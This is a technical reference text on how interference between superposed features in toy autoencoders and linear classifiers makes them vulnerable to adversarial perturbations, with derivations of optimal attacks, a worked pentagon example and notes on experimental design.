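# Adversarial Perturbations That Exploit Interference Between Superposed Features in Toy Models

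## Superposition, interference and adversarial perturbations

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its answer from them. A list of m numbers is a point in an m-dimensional space. Researchers often find that a property of a trained network's input, such as being in French, matches a direction in that space, so that the more strongly the input has the property, the further the point lies along the direction. They call such a property a feature. An m-dimensional space has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but networks seem to represent many more than m features by using directions that overlap. This is called superposition, and it causes interference. When the network computes the value of one feature, every other active feature whose direction overlaps adds a false contribution.

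Adversarial perturbations are small changes to an input, chosen to make a network give a wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe image classifiers that fail on changes too small for a person to see. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed a link between superposition and adversarial perturbations, in which an attacker could push many weakly overlapping features slightly at once so that their interference adds up in one place. They tried this briefly on toy models, very small networks trained on artificial data, where the experimenter chooses the features and can compute every overlap exactly.

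Two later papers extended the idea. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) varied the amount of superposition in the same kind of toy model and measured the effect on its robustness. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used small classifiers and compared attacks found by search with attacks predicted from the geometry.

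### Why extra features pay

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out in full the smallest case, which has two features and one hidden dimension. Each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network could use its one dimension for the first feature and always output 0 for the second, which gives an expected squared error of p. Or it could store the difference, h = (first) − (second), so that the two features point in opposite directions. Researchers call this an antipodal pair. The network then recovers the first feature as the positive part of h and the second as the positive part of −h.

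The antipodal pair reconstructs both features perfectly whenever at most one is on. When both are on they cancel, so h is 0 and both read as absent. This gives a squared error of 2 with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p². A dedicated dimension has an expected squared error of p, so the pair does better for any p below one half. At p = 0.05, the expected errors are 0.05 for the dedicated dimension and 0.005 for the pair.

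So the gain depends on sparsity, the probability S that a feature is zero on a given input (here S = 1 − p), and on a nonlinear readout. A linear readout of h recovers at most half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about linear networks in general, which gain nothing by representing more features than they have dimensions.

### The toy autoencoder

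An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle. The one in Elhage and colleagues takes a list x of n numbers, and each number stands for one feature. Every x_i is 0 with probability S and otherwise takes a random value, uniform between 0 and 1. A matrix W with m rows and n columns, n being larger than m, compresses the list, and the same matrix turned on its side expands it again:

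h = Wx

x' = ReLU(W^T h + b) = ReLU(W^T W x + b)

Column W_i is the direction that represents feature i. The bias vector b holds one adjustable constant per feature. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average squared difference between x and x', and the experimenter can give some features more weight than others.

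Before the bias and the ReLU, the network computes one number for each feature by projecting h onto that feature's direction. This is the readout, and it splits into two parts:

readout of feature i = ‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ (W_i · W_j) x_j, summed over all j other than i

If W_i has length 1, the first part is the feature's own value. The second part is the interference, which is the sum of every other feature's value weighted by its overlap with feature i. Inactive features contribute nothing, so most terms of this sum are zero on sparse data.

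How the network uses its dimensions depends on the sparsity S. Elhage and colleagues trained a version with two hidden dimensions on five features of unequal importance. On dense data (S = 0), it stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two antipodal pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

### The Gram matrix of a pentagon

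The n-by-n Gram matrix G = W^T W contains the inner products between all feature directions. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of those directions, and its off-diagonal entries are the interference between them. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note by Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), interprets G as the effective weights from input features to output features. Under this interpretation, the off-diagonal entries are essentially noise, weights that exist only because the network has fewer dimensions than features.

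When five unit vectors are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.309, while non-neighbours are 144 degrees apart and have a dot product of −0.809.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| **2** | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 |
| **3** | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| **4** | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 |
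| **5** | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 |

Suppose feature 1 has the value 0.8 and the others are off. The five readouts are 0.80, 0.25, −0.65, −0.65 and 0.25, but the correct values are 0.80 followed by four zeros. The ReLU removes the two negative errors without changing the 0.80. A bias of −0.25 removes the two positive errors, since 0.247 − 0.25 is just below zero.

The bias also cuts feature 1 from 0.80 to 0.55. The network can compensate by making its columns longer. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a feature at full strength comes out at 1.0 and its neighbours come out at 0, but a feature with the value 0.3 also comes out at 0. Elhage and colleagues found a compromise in their trained pentagons, which had a slight negative bias and column lengths that differed from 1 to make up for it.

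The ReLU and bias hide interference well as long as features are rarely active together. In one experiment, training with five equally important features, each active on 5% of inputs, produced a regular pentagon. About 77% of these inputs have no active feature, 20% have exactly one, and 2.3% have two or more. The average error therefore depends almost entirely on inputs with at most one active feature, where the ReLU and bias can remove the interference, and this dependence strengthens as S approaches 1.

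The model can reconstruct the remaining 2.3% of inputs badly. If features 1 and 3 both have the value 0.8, their readouts fall to 0.15 each because they overlap negatively. Feature 2, which is off and sits between them on the circle, receives 0.247 from each and reads 0.49. After a bias of −0.25, the output contains only feature 2, even though only features 1 and 3 were present in the input. If all five features have the same value, h is exactly zero, as it is for an empty input, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

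Rearranging the directions cannot eliminate this interference. For n unit vectors in m dimensions, the squared off-diagonal entries of G must add up to at least n(n − m)/m, a classical bound restated by Shi and colleagues. The diagonal entries of G sum to n, so its eigenvalues do too. At most m of them are nonzero, and the sum of squared entries is smallest when those m are equal. For five features in two dimensions the bound is 7.5, and the pentagon meets it exactly. Arrangements of unit vectors that meet the bound are tight frames, in which the directions cover the space evenly and W W^T is a multiple of the identity matrix. Training can change which features interfere and with what sign, but it cannot bring the total below this bound while storing n features at unit length.

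### Features per dimension

A single number for the amount of superposition comes from the size of W. Square all the entries of W and add them up; the result is the squared Frobenius norm, which also equals the sum of the squared column lengths. A feature that the network has learned has a column of length about 1, and a feature that it ignores has a column of length about 0, so the sum roughly counts the features in storage. Dividing by the number of hidden dimensions gives features per dimension:

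F = ‖W‖² / m

A value above 1 means superposition. Antipodal pairs give 2 and the pentagon gives 2.5. (The letters are a trap for anyone who copies the formula from a paper. Gorton and Lewis write n under the fraction line although n is their number of features elsewhere; the divisor is the hidden dimension.)

Elhage and colleagues also ask how much of a dimension each single feature gets. They define the dimensionality of feature i as

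D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ (Ŵ_i · W_j)², summed over all j including i

where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how fully the network represents the feature. The denominator measures how many features share its direction. A feature in an antipodal pair has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the pentagon the squares in any row of G add up to 1 + 2(0.309²) + 2(0.809²) = 2.5, so D = 1/2.5 = 2/5.

Those two values are the reciprocals of 2 and 2.5. When the features fill the space efficiently, their dimensionalities add up to m. If n features of unit length share that total equally, each has a dimensionality of m/n, which is the reciprocal of F = n/m. If they share it unequally, only their average dimensionality equals 1/F, and one value of F can cover features that suffer very different amounts of interference.

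### Perturbations and budgets

A perturbation is a vector δ that the attacker adds to the input. Without a limit on its size, the problem is trivial, because anyone can change a network's answer by changing the whole input. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written epsilon. A norm measures the size of δ. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm, or max norm, is the largest absolute change to any single entry.

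Goodfellow and colleagues justify the max norm by the limited precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards brightness differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range, so a sensible classifier should not change its output if every pixel changes by less than that. The toy autoencoder experiments use the L2 norm instead, with a budget of one tenth of the average length of an input. Stevinson and colleagues attack under both norms.

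A claim that a network withstands epsilon = 0.01 is hard to interpret without knowing the norm. For an input with 100 entries, a max-norm budget of 0.01 lets the attacker change every entry by 0.01, which gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 0.1. Under an L2 budget of 0.01, an attacker who spreads the change equally can move each entry by only 0.001.

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the predicted class changes although the true class does not. An autoencoder has no classes, so the attacker tries to make its reconstruction as wrong as possible within the budget.

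### Average-case and worst-case interference

Training makes the error small on average over the data. On sparse data, most terms in the interference sum are zero, the others have mixed signs and partly cancel, and the bias removes the small remainder. An attacker, however, can choose the size and sign of every change, including slightly negative feature values that the training data never contain, so that every contribution to the target readout has the same sign.

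A rough calculation shows how much more a coordinated perturbation can move a readout than a random one. For 100 unit-length features in 20 dimensions, the size that Gorton and Lewis use, the bound above implies a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.2. Suppose every overlap has exactly that magnitude, with some positive and some negative, and each of the 99 other features changes by 0.01. If the signs of the changes are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the target readout moves by about 0.02. If each sign matches the sign of the overlap, the contributions add and the readout moves by about 0.2. The perturbation has an L2 length of about 0.1 in both cases. On an input where the target feature is absent and nothing else interferes, a bias of −0.1 would remove the random shift but only about half of the coordinated one.

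Gorton and Lewis describe the contrast as two training problems. Ordinary training minimises the average interference over the data, while training on attacked inputs is closer to minimising the largest interference an adversary can arrange. They offer this as intuition, not a derivation. They also appeal to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than it has entries. As Shi and colleagues explain, some of its guarantees cover every sufficiently sparse input, even one an adversary picks, given a suitable W and a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation. Gorton and Lewis's claim that the guarantees hold for random conditions and not for adversarial ones is therefore a little too strong. Those guarantees still do not apply to the toy network under attack, because its decoder is much simpler and a perturbation spread over nearly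 all the features is not sparse.

### Where the idea came from

Elhage and colleagues introduced the connection between superposition and adversarial perturbations by comparing two versions of the first row of W^T W, which holds the weights from every input feature to the first output. Without superposition, the row is (1, 0, 0, 0, ...), and changing any other feature does not affect the first output. With superposition, it looks like (1, e, −e, e, ...), where e is some small overlap, so an attacker can alter the first output by changing the other features. They added that this weakness may persist even with infinite training data. More data fixes errors caused by too few examples, but when the data is sparse, the best possible network of this size uses superposition and so still has the small entries.

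Goodfellow and colleagues had already argued that a linear readout over d inputs, with weights of average size a, moves by epsilon times a times d when an attacker shifts every input by epsilon in the right direction, so with enough inputs, invisible changes add up to a large one. Their argument assumes many nonzero weights. Superposition explains why a network would have them even though, given enough dimensions, its ideal weights would be zero everywhere off the diagonal. Stevinson and colleagues therefore call their account a refinement of the linear explanation, since the small changes add up because of linearity and the overlaps between features determine which changes matter.

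It was unclear from the start how far these results extend beyond toy models. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to guess how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, and pointed out that there are good theories of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition. Gorton and Lewis go further and take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but explicitly do not claim that it is necessary.

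## Deriving the strongest perturbation by hand

The rough calculation for 100 features in 20 dimensions compared a coordinated perturbation with a random one, but an attacker who knows the network's weights can compute the strongest perturbation exactly. Before the final ReLU, each readout of the toy autoencoder is a weighted sum of the inputs, and a short formula gives the bounded input change that shifts a weighted sum the most. Applying this formula to the difference between two readouts gives the strongest perturbation from one class toward another.

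### Moving one readout

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the readout of feature i and may add any vector δ with an L2 length of at most ε. The readout is the dot product of the input with G_i, row i of the Gram matrix, so the perturbation changes it by

G_i · δ = Σ G_ij δ_j, summed over all j

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, and it reaches that size only when they point the same way. The change is therefore at most ε‖G_i‖, and the attacker reaches this maximum with

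δ = ε G_i / ‖G_i‖

The perturbation changes each input in proportion to the overlap between its direction and the target's. Inputs with positive overlap increase, inputs with negative overlap decrease, and inputs with zero overlap don't change. Reversing the sign of every change lowers the readout by as much as the original perturbation raises it. Elhage and colleagues attacked their autoencoders with this perturbation, computing it for each feature and keeping the one that did the most damage.

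The attack gain, the distance the readout moves per unit of budget, is ‖G_i‖. The papers do not work it out for particular arrangements, so the gains that follow are this reference's own calculation. In a tight frame of unit vectors, W W^T equals F times the identity, which gives

‖G_i‖² = W_i^T (W W^T) W_i = F

Every feature then has a gain of √F. Part of this gain does not come from interference, because the attacker also increases the target's own input, which adds the feature itself. That input contributes 1 to the squared gain, so an attacker who leaves it unchanged has a gain of √(F − 1). Without superposition, F is 1 and this interference-only gain is zero.

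For 100 features in 20 dimensions, F is 5, so the gain is 2.24 in total and 2 through interference alone. If each feature is active on a tenth of inputs, the average input has a length of about 1.8, and a budget of one tenth of that is 0.18. The attacker can then move a readout by 0.40, or by 0.36 through interference alone. For comparison, the average active feature has a value of 0.5. Gorton and Lewis write that an adversary can make the accumulated interference arbitrarily large, subject to the budget. In a tight frame, the limit is ε√(F − 1), which is substantial but grows slowly as the network stores more features.

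### No arrangement lowers the average

A different arrangement of the same unit-length features could make some of them harder to attack, but it cannot lower the root-mean-square gain below √F. By the bound on squared overlaps that only tight frames meet, the squared entries of G, including the diagonal, add up to at least n²/m. That sum is also the sum of the squared gains, one for each row, so the average squared gain is at least n/m, which is F. In every arrangement, at least one feature therefore has a gain of √F or more.

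An uneven arrangement only shifts vulnerability from some features to others. Elhage and colleagues describe five features in three dimensions, with three forming a triangle in a plane and two forming an antipodal pair perpendicular to it. The gain is 1.22 for the triangle's features and 1.41 for the pair's. The root-mean-square gain is 1.304, slightly above the minimum of 1.291 for five features in three dimensions.

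A feature's gain is ‖W_i‖²/√D_i, where D_i is its dimensionality. At unit length this is 1/√D_i, so a feature with a dimensionality of 1/2 has a gain of √2. The pentagon with a squared column length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45 has a gain of 2.29, compared with 1.58 at unit length, although the attacker must also overcome the larger bias before a silent feature appears in the output.

Since rearranging the directions does not help, a network can lower its average gain under L2 attack only by storing fewer features or storing them at shorter lengths. This agrees with *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026), which repeated the set-up of Gorton and Lewis and found that networks trained on attacked inputs represent fewer features than ordinary ones. The overlaps between the features they keep cluster near −1, as in antipodal pairs. A network made only of antipodal pairs has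 an F of 2 and a gain of √2 for every feature.

The perturbation that moves one readout furthest may not be the one that damages the whole reconstruction most. Gorton and Lewis prefer a gradient attack for this reason, since they measure damage by total squared error. In a tight frame, the difference between the two attacks comes entirely from the ReLU (own calculation). Before the ReLU, the single-readout attack moves the vector of n readouts a distance of Fε, and no perturbation of the same length can move it further. Only 1/F of this squared movement falls on the target, and the rest is spread over the other readouts. The ReLU removes any change that pushes an inactive feature further below zero, so the remaining damage depends on which features are active in the input.

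### The same attack under a max-norm budget

Under an L-infinity budget the attacker may change every input by up to ε, and has no reason to change any of them by less. The best choice is to move each input by the full ε in the direction that helps:

δ_j = ε × sign(G_ij)

The readout moves by ε Σ|G_ij|, so the gain is the sum of the absolute overlaps in a row of the Gram matrix, including the 1 on the diagonal. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same argument for any linear function.

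Unlike the L2 gain, this sum depends on how the interference is distributed. *Asymptotic Frame Theory for Analog Coding* (2021) notes that a tight frame is good only as a whole, and that even a set of perpendicular directions repeated several times is tight. The table compares three tight arrangements of 100 features in 20 dimensions, using this reference's own numbers. The last row is an upper limit for tight frames, because entries with a fixed sum of squares have the largest sum of absolute values when they are all equal in absolute value.

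| Overlaps with the other 99 features | L2 gain | L-infinity gain | L-infinity gain, interference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four overlaps of 1, the rest 0 | 2.24 | 5 | 4 |
| Spread like a bell curve around 0 | 2.24 | about 17 | about 16 |
| All 0.201 in size | 2.24 | 20.9 | 19.9 |

The first row repeats 20 perpendicular directions five times. No network could use this arrangement, because the five features on each direction would be indistinguishable. The arrangement in the last row may not exist. Datta and Oldroyd (2018), in *Low coherence unit norm tight frames*, explain that tight frames with equal overlaps exist only for some combinations of n and m, and not for seven vectors in three dimensions. The middle row is a reasonable guess for a network that stores its features without much structure.

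The L-infinity gains look much larger mainly because, with 100 inputs, the same ε allows a perturbation with ten times the L2 norm. Per unit of L2 norm, the sign attack in the last row has a gain of 2.09, slightly less than the best L2 attack's 2.24.

With F fixed at 5, enlarging the network to 1,000 features in 200 dimensions leaves the L2 gain at 2.24 but raises the upper limit on the max-norm gain from 20.9 to 64.2. This limit grows with the square root of n, rather than linearly as in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, because the overlaps in a tight frame shrink as the network grows. An L2 budget set as a fraction of the average input length also grows with the square root of n, so the attack gets stronger with size under that rule too.

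### From a readout to a decision

A classifier turns its readouts into a decision, and the attacker wants to change which one is largest. In the classifier of Stevinson and colleagues, each input coordinate is evidence for one class, and the true label is the class with the most total evidence. An encoder matrix W_e compresses the input into m hidden dimensions, and a decoder matrix W_d computes one score per class, called a logit:

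h = W_e x

z_c = w_c · h

Here w_c is row c of W_d, the direction along which the network measures evidence for class c. The network predicts the class with the largest logit. Because the rule that assigns the true label is known, the experimenter can recompute the label after any perturbation to check that it has not changed.

Suppose the network predicts the source class s, and the attacker wants it to predict the target class t. (Stevinson and colleagues write j and k for these classes.) The attacker needs to raise the margin z_t − z_s. Their Proposition 1 gives the best perturbation under an L2 budget, and the proof is short. A perturbation δ changes the hidden state by W_e δ, so the new margin is

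(w_t − w_s) · (h + W_e δ) = (w_t − w_s) · h + δ · W_e^T (w_t − w_s)

The attacker cannot affect the first term. The second is the dot product of δ with a fixed vector,

a = W_e^T (w_t − w_s)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a·δ is at most ε‖a‖, and the attacker reaches that maximum with δ = ε a/‖a‖. The best perturbation is therefore proportional to W_e^T (w_t − w_s), which proves the proposition. The vector w_t − w_s is perpendicular to the boundary where the two logits are equal, and multiplying by W_e^T converts that hidden direction into changes to the inputs.

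The proposition also gives the smallest budget that makes the two logits equal, which is (z_s − z_t)/‖a‖. Under a max-norm budget, the attacker uses the signs of a's entries instead, and the smallest budget is z_s − z_t divided by the sum of the absolute values of those entries (own extension).

### Why unrelated classes move

Entry i of the attack vector is the dot product of column i of W_e with w_t − w_s. In the trained classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues, the encoder's direction for a class and the decoder's direction for the same class were nearly identical. So the push on the input for class c is approximately proportional to

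(overlap of class c with the target) − (overlap of class c with the source)

This is their Corollary 1. Without superposition, both overlaps are zero for every class except the source and the target, and the attacker changes only those two inputs. With superposition, the attacker also changes the inputs for other classes.

A class's entry in the attack vector depends only on the difference between its overlaps with the source and target classes, so it can be zero even when both overlaps are large. Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with two models that each store three classes in two dimensions. In both, class 1 points along the first axis and class 2 along the second. In the first model, class 3 points halfway between them and overlaps with each by 0.707, so an attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the input for class 3 unchanged. In the second model, class 3 points halfway between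 class 1 and the opposite of class 2, so it overlaps with class 1 by 0.707 and with class 2 by −0.707. Its entry in the attack vector is −1.41, larger in magnitude than the entries of −1 for the source and 1 for the target.

By this reference's calculation, the same budget moves the margin 41% further in the second model than in the first, because the attack vector has a length of 2 in the second and 1.41 in the first. Both models have the same rank and the same F of 1.5, so neither number determines how far an attack can move the margin.

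Proposition 1 holds for any linear network, whether or not it uses superposition, so Shi and colleagues caution that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability. Showing that requires comparing the perturbation that flips the network's decision with the one that would flip the true label. The pentagon is small enough to do this by hand.

### A pentagon classifier

The example model has five classes, numbered 0 to 4, with one input each. It stores them as a pentagon of unit vectors in two dimensions, in order around the circle. The encoder and decoder use the same directions, so the logits are G x, where x is the input and G is the Gram matrix from the table of pentagon overlaps. The example and all its numbers are original to this reference.

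The input contains evidence of 0.6 for class 0, 0.3 for class 1 and 0 for the other three. The logits of classes 0 and 1 are 0.693 and 0.485, and the other logits are negative, so the network correctly predicts class 0. The attacker wants it to predict class 1, which is next to class 0 on the circle.

| Class | Overlap with 1 | Overlap with 0 | Attack vector a | Original input | Change | Perturbed input |
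|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.309 | 1 | −0.691 | 0.6 | −0.041 | 0.559 |
| **1** | 1 | 0.309 | 0.691 | 0.3 | 0.041 | 0.341 |
| **2** | 0.309 | −0.809 | 1.118 | 0 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| **3** | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | −0.809 | 0.309 | −1.118 | 0 | −0.067 | −0.067 |

The largest changes are to classes 2 and 4, which are neither the source (class 0) nor the target (class 1). Class 2 is a neighbour of the target and points away from the source, so raising it helps the target and hurts the source. Class 4 is a neighbour of the source and points away from the target, so the attacker lowers it. Class 3 is equally far from both, so the attacker leaves it unchanged.

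The attack vector has a length of 1.859, and the margin is 0.693 − 0.485 = 0.207. The smallest budget that closes the margin is 0.207/1.859, or about 0.112. At that budget both logits are 0.589, and any further push in the same direction makes the network predict class 1. The true label is still class 0, by 0.559 to 0.341. Classes 2 and 4 account for 0.150 of the 0.207 change in the margin.

Without superposition, the five classes would have five perpendicular directions and the logits would equal the inputs. The smallest perturbation that closes the gap lowers class 0 and raises class 1 by 0.15 each, which has an L2 length of 0.212. Both inputs then equal 0.45, so the evidence is tied along with the logits. Any perturbation that changes this network's answer also changes the correct answer, so adversarial examples are impossible. Stevinson and colleagues confirmed this in trained networks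 with as many hidden dimensions as classes, where 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples at any perturbation budget they tested.

In the pentagon, a perturbation in the direction of a is adversarial over a wide range of budgets, from 0.112 to about 0.40. Between these budgets, the network predicts class 1 but the true label is class 0. The range ends at about 0.40 because the evidence for class 1 then equals the evidence for class 0.

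The result is similar under the max norm. The absolute values of the entries of a add up to 3.618, so changing each of four inputs by 0.057 is enough to reach the boundary. Without superposition, the attacker needs to change two inputs by 0.15 each.

### The general formula for two active classes

The pentagon result is one case of a formula that holds for every tight frame of unit vectors in which the encoder and the decoder share their directions. Let the source and the target be the only active classes, let the gap be the difference in their evidence, and let the overlap be the dot product of their two directions. The margin the attacker must close is

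z_s − z_t = gap × (1 − overlap)

The squared length of the attack vector follows from W W^T being F times the identity:

‖a‖² = F ‖w_t − w_s‖² = 2F (1 − overlap)

Dividing the margin by the length of the attack vector gives

budget = gap × √((1 − overlap) / (2F))

For the pentagon, with a gap of 0.3, an overlap of 0.309 and F = 2.5, the formula gives 0.112. With the same gap, no overlap and F = 1, it gives 0.212. The formula is original to this reference.

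A decision's fragility therefore depends on F and on the overlap between the two classes. F is the same for every pair of classes and lowers the budget by a factor of √F. Overlap varies by pair, and classes with similar directions are easier to confuse. With 100 classes in 20 dimensions and an overlap of 0.2, closing a gap of 0.3 takes a budget of 0.085, about 40% of what it would take in a network without superposition. Whether trained networks follow this square-root scaling has to be checked against the measured scaling curves.

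With F = 2 and an overlap of −1, moving between the two partners of an antipodal pair unexpectedly takes a budget of 0.212, the same as without superposition. The attack vector between partners has entries only for the partners themselves, so their logits become equal exactly when the evidence for them does. Two classes from different pairs have an overlap of 0, and moving between them takes a budget of only 0.15, because the attacker can also raise the source's partner and lower the target's.

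Stevinson and colleagues also allow several input coordinates to carry evidence for the same class. If the p coordinates for each class share one direction, the attacker spreads each push over p inputs, and every L2 budget in this section falls by a factor of √p. This happens with or without superposition, so comparisons between networks have to hold p fixed.

### When a third class lies between

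The proposition concerns a pair of classes, but the network compares all of them. Stevinson and colleagues note that the target must also score higher than every other class, so if another class lies between the source and the target, its boundaries may determine the outcome.

This can matter a lot in the pentagon (own calculation). Suppose the evidence for class 0 stays at 0.6, but the 0.3 moves from class 1 to class 2, which is two steps away from class 0 on the circle. Class 1 now has no evidence, but its logit is 0.278 because it lies between the two active classes and overlaps positively with both. The logits of class 0 and class 2 are 0.357 and −0.185.

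For an attack from class 0 to class 2, the pairwise formula gives a budget of 0.180. At that budget the logits of classes 0 and 2 are equal, at 0.086, but class 1's logit is higher, at 0.278, so the network predicts class 1. For the network to predict class 2, that class's logit must also exceed class 1's, which takes a budget of 0.249. If any wrong answer will do, a budget of only 0.043 is enough to make the network predict class 1.

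*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows that the smallest perturbation that changes a linear classifier's prediction is the shortest step to a boundary between the predicted class and any other. To find its size, the experimenter computes (z_s − z_t)/‖a‖ for every possible target t and takes the smallest value. This value is exact for an untargeted attack. For a targeted attack, the pairwise value is only a lower limit, so the experimenter has to confirm that the perturbed input is classified as the target.

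### Inputs that cannot go below zero

The attacks above lower some inputs below zero, as with class 4 in the pentagon table. An experimenter may reasonably forbid this, since the training data contain only values between 0 and 1. Stevinson and colleagues say their search attack clips inputs to the permitted range, whereas Proposition 1 assumes no such limit. The following calculations of how much this restriction weakens the attack are this reference's own.

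In the first pentagon example, the attacker can no longer lower class 4, whose value is already zero. The best remaining perturbation keeps the other entries of the attack vector in the same proportions. Their length is 1.485 instead of 1.859, so the smallest sufficient budget rises by about 25%, from 0.112 to about 0.140. This is still well below the 0.212 needed without superposition. The perturbed input is 0.535 for class 0, 0.365 for class 1 and 0.105 for class 2.

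The ban on negative feature values matters most when few features are active, because the attacker can raise or lower an active feature but can only raise a silent one. To make a silent feature appear active on an empty input, the attacker can therefore use only features that overlap positively with it. To suppress the only active feature in an input, the attacker can use only features that overlap negatively with it.

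For a feature in a pentagon of unit vectors, the two neighbours have overlaps of 0.309 and the two non-neighbours have overlaps of −0.809. This gives the following interference-only gains under an L2 budget:

| | Fabricate a silent feature | Suppress an active feature |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs may go below zero | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Inputs must stay at zero or above | 0.44 | 1.14 |

Under the ban, suppression loses almost none of its strength, while fabrication loses nearly two thirds. This asymmetry comes from training. Elhage and colleagues point out that when only one feature is active, the ReLU removes negative interference so that it doesn't add to the loss, and training therefore favors negative overlaps over positive ones. In the extreme case, an antipodal pair, a feature's only overlap is −1, with its partner, so raising the partner can suppress the feature but never fabricate it.

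The bias widens the gap between fabrication and suppression. With a bias of −0.25, fabricating a feature through interference takes a budget of 0.57 before the silent feature shows any output. Suppression takes effect immediately, and a budget of 0.48 completely removes a feature with a value of 0.8. In a network whose overlaps are equally often positive and negative, the geometry would make neither attack easier than the other. With 100 features in 20 dimensions and very sparse inputs, the interference-only gain would fall from 2 to about 1.4 in both directions, and only the bias would make fabrication harder than suppression.

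Clipping also changes the direction of the best attack. In the example with evidence of 0.6 and 0.3, a perturbation that keeps every input at zero or above can have a cosine similarity of at most 0.80 with the direction in Proposition 1. Stevinson and colleagues report similarities between 0.92 and 0.97 for the attacks their search found. Anyone who repeats that comparison should record whether the attack code clips its inputs, because on sparse data a correct attack can match the formula less closely with clipping than without it.

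## Building the model and running the attack

The formulas for the strongest perturbation assume a trained network. Testing them requires training one, choosing an attack and deciding what counts as damage. The published experiments differ on almost all of these choices, and some of the differences are large enough to change the result.

### Autoencoder or classifier

Gorton and Lewis use the tied autoencoder, in which one matrix both compresses and expands the input, with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions. Every feature has the same importance, so the loss is plain mean squared error. They vary superposition indirectly by training 30 models on data whose density falls by a constant ratio from 1 to 0.1, since the networks store more features as the data gets sparser. Before measuring any attack, they check that features per dimension (F) rises as density falls.

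With 100 unit-length features in 20 dimensions, F cannot go above 5. To study feature geometry, Elhage and colleagues used 400 features and 30 dimensions, which allows a higher F. They found that the number of features makes no difference as long as it is much larger than the number of dimensions, and that doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features the network learns.

Stevinson and colleagues trained a classifier on what they call the argmax task. The input is k blocks of p numbers, one block per class. The numbers follow the same sparse distribution as the autoencoder's inputs, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. Training adjusts the linear encoder and decoder to minimise cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability. They trained five models with different random seeds for each configuration, and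 the models reached more than 95% accuracy.

A linear classifier gains from superposition, while a linear autoencoder does not, because the classifier only has to rank the classes. Interference does no harm as long as the correct class still has the largest logit, so comparing the logits serves the same purpose as the ReLU and bias in a nonlinear autoencoder.

| | Autoencoder | Argmax classifier |
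|---|---|---|
| Task | Reproduce every feature | Name the class with the most evidence |
| Sizes | 100 features in 20 dimensions | 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 30 in 10, 90 in 30 |
| Weights | One matrix, used in both directions | Separate encoder and decoder |
| Nonlinearity | ReLU on the output | None in the main version |
| What sets the superposition | Sparsity of the training data | The choice of k and m |
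| Control without superposition | Same network, dense data | m = k |
| Damage | Squared error | Wrong class, true label unchanged |

The autoencoder is better for studying which feature arrangements a network learns on its own, and for seeing how an attack affects every feature at once. Its main drawback is that changing the sparsity changes both the network and the test inputs, so either could cause a difference in robustness.

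The classifier avoids this problem because the experimenter can change k/m without changing S. It also allows adversarial examples in the strict sense, since the network gives a definite answer and a formula gives the correct one. Changing m alters the network's capacity as well as its superposition, so Stevinson and colleagues vary k at two fixed values of m and compare networks with the same k/m but different m. Clean accuracy can also fall as k/m rises, so robust accuracy should be reported with clean accuracy, or the attack should use only inputs that the network classifies correctly.

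Sparse data for the argmax task include samples in which every input is zero. With six classes, one input per class and S = 0.9, these make up 53% of samples (own calculation). Every block in such a sample has the same sum, so the label depends on how the code breaks ties. Any increase to one input, however small, then makes that input's class the correct label. An experimenter should discard these samples and draw new ones.

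### Dead classes in the small ReLU model

Stevinson and colleagues also trained a version that adds a bias to each logit and then applies a ReLU, to check that their results do not depend on the network being linear. It reached 94% accuracy with 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 97% with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. They did not report the network with six classes in two dimensions because some of its classes died during training.

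In the six-class model, nearly every sample has a single active input. When only class c is active, its logit before the ReLU is the input's value times the overlap between the encoder and decoder directions for c, plus the bias. The encoder and decoder start with separate random weights, so this overlap can be negative. The ReLU then outputs zero for c on the very samples needed to learn it, and passes no gradient back to its weights. Other inputs are almost never active at the same time to raise the logit above zero, so the network never learns to recognise c. If each overlap independently has an even chance of starting positive, all six start positive in only one run out of 64 on average.

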